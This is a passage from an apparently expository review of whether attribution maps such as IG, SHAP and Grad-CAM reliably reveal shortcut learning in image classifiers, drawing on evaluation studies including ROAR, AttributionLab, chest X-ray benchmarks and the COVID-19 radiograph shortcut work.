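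These tests assume that the score falls because information was removed, not because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to about 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information was still there but the original network could not use it.

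### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues used this retraining in a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed an attribution map for every training and test image, replaced a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the maps rank the pixels that the network needs most highest, the new network's accuracy should be low. They repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels.

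For IG they used a black baseline and 25 steps. For comparison, they removed pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that does not use the network at all. With 90% of the pixels removed, the retrained networks reached the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Images | Undamaged | Random | Edge filter | IG | Squared IG, averaged over noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
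| ImageNet (objects) | 76.68 | 63.53 | 65.94 | 68.20 | 29.41 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 66.65 | 38.12 | 44.33 | 60.30 | 14.93 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 84.54 | 68.37 | 69.58 | 80.87 | 27.81 |

On all three image datasets, removing the pixels that IG ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. On the bird photographs, removing 90% of the pixels lowered accuracy by only about six points.

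The treatment of signs is part of the explanation. Hooker and colleagues removed pixels in order from the most positive to the most negative attribution, so the last tenth left in the image had the lowest attributions. Strongly negative pixels can be as informative as strongly positive ones, and the new network could learn from them. When the attributions were squared first, which makes them all positive, IG did slightly better than random removal. The larger improvement in the table's last column came from squaring the maps of 15 noisy copies of each image and averaging them.

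IG thus does better in ROAR without the signs of its attributions, but better in the randomisation test with them. These results are compatible because ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels carry information about the class, while the randomisation test measures whether the map depends on the weights. An auditor who discards the signs may locate the evidence better, but loses the part of the map that depends most visibly on the network.

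Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the network that Hooker and colleagues test is no longer the one that produced the maps. Suppose a network recognises birds only by their heads, and its maps highlight the heads. A new network trained on headless birds can learn to use the wings, so its accuracy may hardly fall, and ROAR would give a poor score to a correct map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the test may show no drop until all the redundant features are gone, and they suggest looking for sudden falls in accuracy as more pixels are removed. They also tested an artificial data set with 16 features, four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look reasonable. With retraining, accuracy correctly held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones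 were left.

Later results suggest that ROAR is also biased toward smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With IG and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Methods with smoother maps did much better, and smoothing another method's maps raised its score to match theirs.

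Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, explain why such an improvement proves little. Blurring a finished map uses neither the network nor the data, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet they found that this kind of processing often improved ROAR scores on CIFAR-10, house numbers and photographs of birds, and they traced the effect to a bias towards blurry masks. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels have similar colours. If a map's highest values lie on scattered pixels, the neighbours of each removed pixel still show roughly what was there, while removing a solid patch removes the neighbours too. Part of the reason for IG's poor results may therefore be that its maps are speckled, whether or not the speckles are in the right places.

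### A network built by hand

In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues built a network by hand, so they know what it computes and can check maps against it directly. Designing the images alone would not have been enough, because a trained network may not use every informative object. One they trained on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge reached 100% accuracy while ignoring those in the centre. Scoring maps against all the designed objects would have penalised a faithful map.

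The hand-built network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Given an image of several coloured patches on a plain background, it finds the colour that covers the most pixels. Every pixel in a patch counts equally. Pixels of the explained colour raise its probability, and pixels of the other patch colours lower it through softmax, so the correct map is known, including the sign of each pixel's contribution.

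They rescale the attributions to lie between −1 and 1, then score each map on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is high when all relevant pixels receive strong attributions. A method passes if its F1 score, which combines the two, is at least 0.5. If one relevant pixel has an attribution of 1, the other 99 have 0.1, and all irrelevant pixels have 0, precision is perfect but recall is only 0.11, so the map fails. That is fair here because all 100 pixels matter equally, but the map would be good enough for an auditor who only wanted to find the patch.

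IG passed when its baseline was the true background but failed when it was black. DeepSHAP passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored signs but failed when they compared positive and negative attributions separately. It found the patches but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The researchers saw the same pattern in a trained VGG-16 network with ImageNet photographs, for which the correct map is unknown. An auditor can therefore use a DeepSHAP map to locate relevant pixels, but should not conclude from the map's colours that a pixel raised or lowered the score.

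They also tested LIME, a close relative of KernelSHAP that weights the partly covered images differently. LIME failed when an older algorithm divided the picture into regions, but passed when the regions came from Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects. These results don't include KernelSHAP, but it also gives all pixels in a region the same credit, so poorly drawn regions should cause similar problems.

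A method that fails in AttributionLab is unreliable for at least one network in that setting, but a method that passes may still fail on other networks. The hand-built colour detectors respond only within one brightness level of the target colour and are flat everywhere else, which is not typical of a trained network. Zhang and colleagues also did not build a vision transformer.

### When methods and tests disagree

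For a trained network, an auditor might hope that several methods would at least agree. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, compared maps from nine methods, including IG and KernelSHAP, for a ResNet-50 classifier. They measured agreement by intersection over union, the area that two maps both highlight divided by the area that at least one of them highlights. On Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, the overlap between LIME and Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a late layer of the network, was often below 0.4. If two highlighted areas have the same size, a value of 0.4 means that they share 57% of their pixels. Overlap between other pairs, including pairs with SHAP or IG, was similarly low. (The study also compares the maps with the outlines of the objects, but a faithful map need not match an outline.)

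Somani and Prasad suggest treating agreement between methods as a sign of stability, not as proof of correctness. For example, two methods that both use a black baseline will give no credit to a black ink mark, even if the model relies on it. Disagreement doesn't prove an error either. IG can highlight scattered pixels where KernelSHAP highlights whole regions, so their maps may overlap little even if both locate the evidence correctly. The two methods can also define contribution differently, as in the earlier example where the output was the smaller of two inputs. People can also deliberately distort a map without changing the model's predictions.

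The tests also give conflicting results. Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which blurs patches of the image and checks whether the changes in the output match the map. Guided backpropagation did worse than IG in the randomisation test but substantially better in the occlusion test. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, IG seemed to work when they deleted pixels without retraining the model, but did worse than chance when they retrained it.

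AttributionLab can be used to test the metrics that evaluate attribution methods, because the correct ranking of the methods is known. Besides insertion and deletion, Zhang and colleagues examined Sensitivity-N, which removes groups of pixels and checks whether the sum of their attributions tracks the change in the score. Its ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct ranking, but the correlation fell to 0.65 when the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. Sensitivity-N was the best of the three metrics in both conditions, although its correlation fell slightly more than that of deletion.

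Zhang, Torres Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) evaluate saliency maps across methods and metrics in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, and cite recent studies that found significant limitations and inconsistencies in such maps. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) argue that the metrics used to evaluate these maps may also be unreliable, because many rest on intuition. They propose checking the metrics with concepts from psychometrics, the field that examines whether a psychological test gives consistent results and measures what it is supposed to measure.

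## How are the maps used to check where a classifier looks?

In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues could check maps against the known workings of a network. Auditors of real classifiers lack that knowledge, so they usually compare a map with the part of the image that should matter, such as a lesion that a doctor has outlined. If most of the attribution falls inside the outline, the classifier passes, and if it falls elsewhere, the auditor suspects a shortcut. The comparison is quick and easy to automate, but it tests the classifier and the attribution method together. It also assumes that the classifier shouldn't use evidence outside the outline.

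### The steps of an audit

The auditor starts with images in which experts have outlined the object or disease, or at least drawn a box around it. Many audits keep only the images that the network classified correctly, which can exclude the most informative cases. For example, a skin-cancer network that treats a coloured sticker as a sign of a benign lesion will misclassify many malignant lesions with stickers, and such an audit will exclude those images.

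The next step is to compute a map for each image, normally for the correct class. When the network misclassifies an image, that map shows the evidence for the correct class, so an auditor who wants to understand the error also needs a map for the predicted class, which shows what led to it.

A program then calculates how well each map overlaps the marked region, and the auditor looks at the images with the lowest scores. An average alone can hide a rare shortcut. Suppose 60% of the attribution normally falls on the lung, but in one radiograph out of twenty, all of it falls on a hospital tag. The average drops only to 57%, but the affected radiographs rank last, where the auditor can see that they share a tag. The auditor should also check some high-scoring images, because a spurious feature on the object itself does not lower the score.

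### Measuring the overlap

The simplest score is the share of attribution inside the marked region $B$. If $a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, the share is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

Taking absolute values changes the share of attribution that falls inside the region. If the attributions inside are all positive and add up to 1.2, and those outside are all negative and add up to −0.2, the inside share is 120% with signed values, 86% with absolute values, and 100% when only positive attributions are counted.

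The share of attribution inside a region means little without the region's size. Suppose a box covers 10% of the image and contains 40% of the attribution, four times what an even spread would put there. The other 90% of the image contains 60% of the attribution, two thirds of what an even spread would give it, so an average pixel inside the box has six times the attribution of an average pixel outside. A box that covers 80% of the image and contains 85% of the attribution has a higher share, but only 1.06 times what an even spread would give. Putting all the attribution in that box would raise the ratio to only 1.25, so these ratios are hard to compare between large and small objects.

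Comparing a map with an even spread is also a weak test, because IG with a black baseline gives bright objects more attribution even when the network's weights are random. A stricter test compares the map with one from a randomised copy of the network for the same image.

The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest attribution. An image counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside the region, and the hit rate is the share of images that are hits. Intersection over union (IoU), which Somani and Prasad used to compare maps with each other, can also compare a map with an outlined region. The program picks a threshold and treats every pixel above it as highlighted. If the highlighted area covers 12% of the image, the outlined region covers 10%, and they share 6%, the IoU is 6/16, or 0.375. A speckled map gets a low IoU even if every highlighted pixel is inside the region. For example,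 a map that highlights every fourth pixel of the region and nothing else has an IoU of 0.25.

The scores can contradict each other for a single map. Take the earlier 224 by 224 radiograph, in which a tag of 10 pixels and a lung area of 5,000 pixels contributed 0.5 each. Measured against the outline of the lung area, the map scores as follows:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of attribution | 0.5 |
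| Share relative to an even spread | About 5 |
| Pointing game | Miss |
| IoU, highlighting pixels above half the maximum | 0 |

The first two results suggest that the network uses the lung, but the last two suggest that it does not. An audit report that gives only one of these scores can therefore omit half of the evidence.

### Comparing maps with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared IG, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ with human experts. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on test images from CheXpert, a large public collection, to serve as the reference. Three other radiologists marked the same images to give a human score for comparison. The researchers tested each method on three network architectures, averaging across 30 trained networks each time, and scored only radiographs where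 the network had correctly reported the finding.

Grad-CAM with the DenseNet-121 network scored highest on both IoU and hit rate, but on average its IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The IoU gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, the maps scored 56.1% higher than the radiologists. The radiologists' IoU never exceeded 0.720, because experts disagree about where a disease ends. This disagreement affects hit rate less, since two doctors can point to the same abnormality and draw different borders around it.

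The maps did worse on findings that were small or irregular in shape, which is discouraging for anyone looking for small spurious features. One of the ten categories gives a rough idea of the problem. "Support devices" includes chest tubes, the objects that Zech and colleagues feared a network could mistake for a collapsed lung. The network recognised the presence of a device with an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the map lay on the device in only 35.7% of the radiographs, and the IoU was 0.163. If a map often misses a tube when the network's task is to find tubes, it could also miss one that serves as a shortcut. (The network may also have inferred the device from other signs of a seriously ill patient, in which case the map was right to highlight something else.)

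Saporta and colleagues explain that their results cannot distinguish between three causes of low overlap, which are a good map of a network that relies on a confounder, a bad map of a network that recognizes the disease correctly, and a bad map of a bad network. An auditor who assumes the first may reject a sound classifier. Saporta and colleagues conclude that these maps should not be used to judge whether a network relies on the right part of an image. The journal version extended the comparison to seven methods. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reaches a similarly cautious conclusion.

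They also found that maps matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, though the rank correlation over all findings was only 0.285. They suggest that maps may be safer as a decision aid when the network makes a confident positive prediction. This is of little help in a shortcut audit, because a shortcut can also make a network confident.

### Plausible maps for wrong diagnoses

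A map that highlights diseased tissue can persuade a reviewer that a diagnosis is correct. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) tested whether it should in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, which examined errors as well as correct predictions. They computed 1,528 IG maps for three networks on radiographs from VinDr-CXR, a public collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of findings, and used only the boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed.

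For correct predictions, the highest share of attribution inside the boxes for any network was 0.153. Whether this is poor depends on how much of the image the boxes cover. It is about three times what evenly spread attribution would give if they cover 5% of the image, but about the same if they cover 15%.

Zain and colleagues made such a correction when they examined false positives. They compared each result with a null value, the overlap expected by chance, which they calculated by formula. When a network named the wrong finding, IG still concentrated more attribution on real abnormalities than the null value predicts. The pooled difference was +9.8%, with a p-value of $7.4 \times 10^{-16}$. Chance is an implausible explanation for this effect, but the effect is modest. Its direction matters more for an audit, because a reviewer could see a real abnormality highlighted and accept the wrong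 label.

They divided missed findings into "attentive" ones, where the map highlighted the abnormality that the network failed to report, and "blind" ones. For Swin-B, a vision transformer, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. An enlarged heart takes up much of the radiograph, so the map may have overlapped its large box more easily.

The researchers also ran the weight-randomisation test. DenseNet-121 narrowly failed, with a correlation of 0.512 between its maps before and after randomisation. The correlation was 0.263 for a second network and −0.164 for Swin-B. Some of the overlap for DenseNet-121 may therefore come from the structure of the radiographs rather than from what the network learned. Another limitation is that the researchers explained only each network's top prediction, which excluded three important findings, including collapsed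 lung.

### Removing patches from a vision transformer

Overlap scores don't require IG or Shapley values. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measured the effect of removing parts of ImageNet photographs. Their vision transformer turns each of an image's 196 patches into a list of numbers called a token. Because the network can process fewer tokens, they could drop a patch without filling the gap with black or grey. This avoids choosing a baseline, although a network trained only on complete images may still respond oddly to a missing patch.

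If $\hat y$ is the network's confidence in the correct class and $\hat y_{-k}$ is its confidence without token $k$, the influence of the token is

$$\delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

This is one of the marginal contributions that a Shapley value averages, the one in which the patch joins all the others, and it has a weight of 1/196. Unlike the Shapley value, it distinguishes the three earlier models that combined a lung and a hospital tag in different ways. But it can miss redundant features. If a photograph contains two identical watermarks and either one is enough for the network's prediction, removing just one has no effect, so both get an influence of zero.

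Kang and colleagues use two ratios to compare the influences outside and inside a box around the object. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) divides the average influence outside the box by the average inside it. The Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) divides the highest influence outside by the highest inside. For the earlier map with 40% of the attribution in a box covering 10% of the image, a ratio of averages would be 1/6.

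The two indices detect different problems. Suppose the box contains 40 tokens with an average influence of 0.004 and a maximum of 0.02. A watermark covers two of the 156 tokens outside the box, each with an influence of 0.05, and the other 154 have no influence. The A-TSI is then 0.16, which looks acceptable, but the M-TSI is 2.5. Influence spread across the background instead raises the average without making any single token dominant.

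Kang and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture differed substantially in how much they relied on cues outside the box, depending on how they had been trained. For certain classes, several networks relied strongly on such cues in many images, and common sources included watermarks and background artefacts. They take an index above 1 to indicate a spurious correlation, but evidence outside the box may be legitimate. A large object can also raise the index because its evidence is spread over many tokens, so removing any one of them may barely matter, which lowers the denominator.

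### Does attribution on the background mean a shortcut?

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) examine this inference in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using synthetic images of traffic signs. They describe a common practice in which researchers measure the influence of image regions with methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, and combine the result with knowledge of where the object is. Synthetic images let experimenters control whether certain backgrounds accompany certain signs. In ordinary street photographs, a deer warning sign usually stands near trees, and there is no matching set of photographs without them.

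That example also shows that a feature's location alone does not make it spurious. Trees are common near deer signs on real roads, so they may help a classifier when mud covers the sign. They become a problem if the car must recognise the same sign at a roadworks depot, or if the classifier reports a deer sign whenever an image contains a forest.

ImageNet contains many such cases. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) measured how often networks detected a class in the background, before and after covering the object. For some classes, the rate stayed near 100% in every architecture even with the object covered. The background evidence for "basketball" often coincided with players and the court, while the evidence for "bearskin", a tall fur hat worn by guards, often coincided with military uniforms. A map that highlights the court would indicate a problem in a program that guides a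 robot to pick up a basketball, but not in one that sorts news photographs by sport, which could reasonably use the court.

Medical evidence outside the radiologist's box can also be legitimate. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to collect around the lungs, so a network trained to detect the fluid can reasonably use heart size. If the box contains only the fluid, attribution on the heart counts as an error. Before treating low overlap as evidence of a shortcut, an auditor therefore has to consider whether the map is accurate, whether the box contains all the relevant evidence, and whether the feature outside it will still predict the disease where the clinic plans to use the network.

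### When high overlap hides the problem

A spurious feature inside the box produces the opposite error, and colour is the clearest case. If the training data contain mostly red sevens and green threes, a network can classify the digits by colour, and the evidence it uses still lies exactly on the digit. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) omits attribution maps for its coloured digits because a map cannot meaningfully single out a property of the whole digit.

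The same paper shows a less obvious case, in which a classifier identifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities. The classifier divides images among branches, some for images where the spurious feature agrees with the label and some for harder ones. Grad-CAM highlighted the face in an easy branch and the hair in a hard one. A box around the head would contain both, so the branch that used the face would still score well. With skin lesions, where the coloured patch lies beside the lesion, the maps did separate the two cues. The paper shows five random images per branch, which is enough to illustrate the problem but not to measure how often it occurs.

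Attribution can also fall on the object while something else influences the prediction. *Lost in Context* (2024) gives the example of a map that highlights a sofa even though the sofa's surroundings, a lakeside or coast, affect the network's output. This map would count as a success under an overlap score.

Maps may also favour whatever stands out visually. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution methods may appear to work because the informative part of an image is often also the most conspicuous. Brain lesions stand out from surrounding tissue on many scans, as do cancerous cells under a microscope. A map that merely followed contrast would overlap well with an expert's outline. The paper calls for new tests in which informative features blend into the background, and for a second look at studies that reported success.

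A classifier's heat maps can highlight the right areas even when its dataset is biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux describe a system that first separated the lungs from the rest of the radiograph and then classified the disease. Its heat maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, agreed with areas that radiologists consider important. But its results differed between internal and external data, which indicated a bias in the database. If segmentation removes everything outside the lungs, a heat map can hardly highlight anything else, but the brightness and texture of the lungs may still reveal where an image came from.

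### The COVID-19 radiographs

In 2020, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks and investigated what these networks had learned.

Before making any maps, the researchers suspected that the shortage of data on a new disease would encourage shortcuts, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where they worked. Many developers had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so every systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. The researchers call this worst-case confounding.

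They reproduced it in their first dataset. The negative images came from an NIH collection of 112,120 radiographs, and the 408 positive ones came from a repository of images from scientific publications and websites. The second dataset, which was meant to be fairer, took its negative images from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and its positive ones from several hospitals in the same regional system. The main network was again a DenseNet-121.

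The first test compared the networks' accuracy on images from their training source and from another source. The networks did very well on new images from the first dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. (Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a fall from 1.0 to 0.75 would be such a loss if performance is measured from that baseline.) Networks trained on the Valencia data also did well on their own dataset and poorly on the other, so drawing both classes from one region had not solved the problem.

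DeGrave and colleagues then tested explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler networks did not generalise better. Different definitions of the disease did not explain the gap either. Images from publications probably show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients with normal lungs. The gap remained when the researchers relabelled the Valencia images so that only those with signs noted by a radiologist counted as positive. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* confirms that the researchers searched for particular shortcuts after these drops in performance.

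That search used expected gradients, which average IG over many real baselines, in this case COVID-negative training images. Each map therefore compared a radiograph with the typical negative case. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the left-or-right markers, whose style differed between the sources, and arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the repository of published images. Others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. For one positive radiograph, the map highlighted the bottom corners most strongly, and for another it highlighted only the diaphragm.

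On their own, the maps showed only that the method assigned credit to markers and edges in particular images. They couldn't show how much accuracy the networks would lose at another hospital, or whether heat over the lungs reflected disease or a difference in exposure. Because the display colours pixels by percentile, it also doesn't show how much of the score the markers accounted for. The maps did give the researchers a list of things to test. Earlier work had already made markers suspect, but the repeated heat over shoulders and collarbones in positive images suggested a cue that few people would have thought to look for.

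The researchers next trained CycleGAN, a pair of neural networks, to turn negative radiographs into positive-looking ones and vice versa. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but also frequently added or removed markers and altered the image borders. Because CycleGAN learns from the collections of negative and positive radiographs and not from the classifier, these changes show how the collections differ. To test whether the classifiers respond to these changes, DeGrave and colleagues ran them on the translated images, and they reliably predicted the new class. This result does not show which change mattered, because the translation alters lungs, markers and borders together.

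Edits by hand did. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph and measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a predicted probability $p$. They compared each change with the effect of 1,000 random patches of the same size:

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-style marker on the positive image | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
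| Positive-style marker on the negative image | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The counts follow from the reported p-values. An increase of 13.85 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to raise a probability of one in a million to about one half. The shoulder edit tested an idea drawn from the maps. Shoulders tend to reach the upper border in positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones. This difference comes from how the patients were positioned and has no medical meaning here. Moving the shoulders up multiplied the odds by about 700.

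These edits are strong evidence that the networks responded to markers and shoulder position in the edited images. The p-values come from comparing patches within those images, so they do not measure how many patients' predictions would change or how much of the lost performance is due to each shortcut.

The performance that the classifiers kept on the second dataset may not come from detecting the disease either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a COVID-19 classifier could use this information at a new hospital as well. This doesn't show that their classifiers did use it. Their evidence on positioning is stronger, because the shoulder edit changed the output and the difference in positioning appeared in both datasets. A network that relied on this shortcut could therefore keep some of its accuracy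 in an external test.

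## Do the maps show a spurious feature that was planted on purpose?

DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that their COVID-19 networks responded to markers and shoulder position, but they had no complete list of what the networks used, so nobody knows what the maps missed. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a spurious feature. They add a tag, a stripe or a background to the training images of one class, train a network, and check whether its maps highlight the addition. Because they know where the feature is, they can count hits and misses. They can also train a second network on unaltered images and check whether its maps highlight the feature, which would be a false alarm.

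### Making a network rely on the planted feature

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs in pictures that always showed birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest. The network then told empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Using 190 images, they compared each method's maps with an ideal map that puts all the attribution on the background. The structural similarity was 0.70 for IG, 0.63 for expected gradients and 0.58 for KernelSHAP, while random noise scored almost zero.

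A second comparison gave higher values, 0.85 for IG and expected gradients and 0.78 for KernelSHAP. This comparison is easier to pass because it weights the ideal map by the attributions for the background without an animal. A method that highlighted the wrong part of the sky, with or without a bird in the image, could still score well. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can reveal reliance on a planted background.

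The ideal map is correct only if the network ignores the animals. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate when shown only the background, only the animal, or both. An accurate map of this network should therefore highlight the animal too. They also point out that a background with a dog-shaped hole in it still reveals the dog, so attribution outside the animal could reflect its outline.

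This objection also applies to a later version of the experiment. In an example from *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), IG highlighted both an object and the blue sky behind it. A variant of IG that squares the attributions and averages them over noisy copies of the image highlighted the sky. The paper presents the variant as more promising for finding the shortcut, but if the network also used the object, plain IG gave the more accurate map.

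High test accuracy cannot settle what the network used, because test images, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes, often share the spurious correlations of the training images. Zhou and colleagues therefore make the original evidence unreliable by reassigning the labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and otherwise flip it. They then add the planted feature according to the new label. A network that ignores this feature has an expected accuracy of at most

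$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random, so the original photographs contain no information about them. If a watermark appears on every image with a positive new label and on no others, a network must use the watermark to reach 95% accuracy. On a test set of 200 images, a network that guessed would have a probability below $10^{-40}$ of getting at least 190 right.

The experimenter must also count attribution in the right area. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could use only the top of each image and classify the image as negative if there is no watermark there. The correct map for a negative image would then highlight the empty strip at the top, but an experimenter who counted only attribution on the visible watermark would call this an error. Zhou and colleagues count attribution anywhere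 the planted feature could have been, so they also capture reliance on its absence.

### Five artefacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues used this procedure on photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They planted one of five artefacts: blur around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, or a watermark. They trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random artefact, with $r = 0.5$. For the about 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured the share of absolute attribution inside the area where the artefact could appear. They expected a share close to 100%, since nothing else in the images predicts the label.

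None of the five methods reached it consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside an area that covered 40% of the image on average. By these averages, a pixel inside the area received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside, so the artefact stood out, but nearly a third of the attribution fell on parts of the image that were unrelated to the label. "SHAP" here was GradientSHAP with the whole test set as its baselines, so the result is better evidence about expected gradients than about Shapley values of regions. The other methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM and LIME. The experiment did not test IG with a single baseline.

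How well the methods performed depended heavily on the artefact. For watermarks, the share of SHAP attribution that fell on the watermark rose as the network became more accurate during training, as it should when a network learns to use the watermark. The trend was weak or erratic for other artefacts and methods. SHAP also gave larger watermarks more attribution, although networks relied on the small ones just as much. This limits its value for audits, because people need maps more for small watermarks than for large ones, which they can find without a map.

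The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks try to detect a watermark and output "negative" by default when they find none. An auditor who maps only negative predictions could therefore miss the shortcut.

They also raised $r$ to make the original labels partly reliable. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the network is always right. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the artefact alone gives 1, and the bird alone gives at most 0.8. The artefact therefore contributes 0.5 when it is added first and at least 0.2 when it is added second, for an average of at least 0.35. That is 70% of the total gain of 0.5. In general, the artefact's share should be at least $1.5 - r$.

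SHAP's share fell as $r$ rose for watermarks, in line with this reasoning, but showed no such trend for the other artefacts. A map outside the bound isn't necessarily wrong, because the bound divides the accuracy measured over a whole data set, while a SHAP map divides the score of one image.

### Artefacts in chest radiographs

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained a ResNet-50 to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert radiographs. They planted one of three artefacts in a share of the positive images that ranged from 0% to 100%: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion, so the AUC rose with that proportion and came close to 1 at 100%. The method they call SHAP is Partition SHAP, which divides credit among blocks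 of the image.

They kept the original labels and evaluated only images where adding or removing the artefact changed the predicted class, so the network certainly relied on the artefact in these images. Their main score is the share of the artefact's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. A random map would score about 0.1. The score favours small artefacts, since one that covers 20% of the image can score at most 0.5 even with a perfect map.

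SHAP detected the tag extremely well but the bright lines poorly. Sun and colleagues explain that a small tag is more likely to fit entirely within one of the regions that SHAP assigns credit to. A thin line across the whole image passes through many blocks, each of which also contains ordinary anatomy. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM did poorly, and guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on an artefact. Sun and colleagues did not test IG.

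Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking standard networks and write that it can reliably identify a false reliance. Given their result for bright lines, the claim should be narrower: SHAP works well for a compact tag whose location the experimenter knows. They did not test whether someone unaware of the tag would notice it on the maps, and they name experiments with people as the next step.

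### Highlighting an object that doesn't matter

A method could pass all these tests by highlighting every conspicuous object. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) therefore tests for false positives. Its benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 pictures in which an object, such as a dog or a backpack, is pasted into a scene, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. Each of the ten object types appears equally often in each of the ten scene types, so the objects carry no information about the scene. A network trained to name the scene correctly classified 94.0% of the pictures with objects and 95.5% of the same scenes without them.

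An object should therefore receive less attribution than the scenery it covers, because that scenery would have helped the classifier. Yang and Kim counted how often this happened, and random regions gave about 50%. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM produced fewer false positives than the other methods, including IG.

They also varied how many of the scene classes contained a dog. A dog helps a classifier identify the scene if it appears in only one class, but not if it appears in all ten. Among the heat-map methods, only Grad-CAM's attributions followed this change closely. The others changed much less, so an auditor could learn little from their maps about whether the dog was a strong shortcut or irrelevant.

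In a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed any of the class scores. In over 80% of the pictures, most methods, though not the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, still gave the dog's area much more attribution than the scenery it replaced. The dog was clearly visible on the IG map. They attribute this to multiplication by the input, which also makes bright objects stand out on the maps of random networks.

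However, the test may overstate IG's error. If a network adds up the contributions of different regions, a dog that leaves the score unchanged has the same total IG attribution as the scenery it replaced. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so a dog with large positive and negative attributions that cancel would still count as a false positive. An auditor who looks at only the positive values would make the same mistake.

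### Tags, stripes and blur

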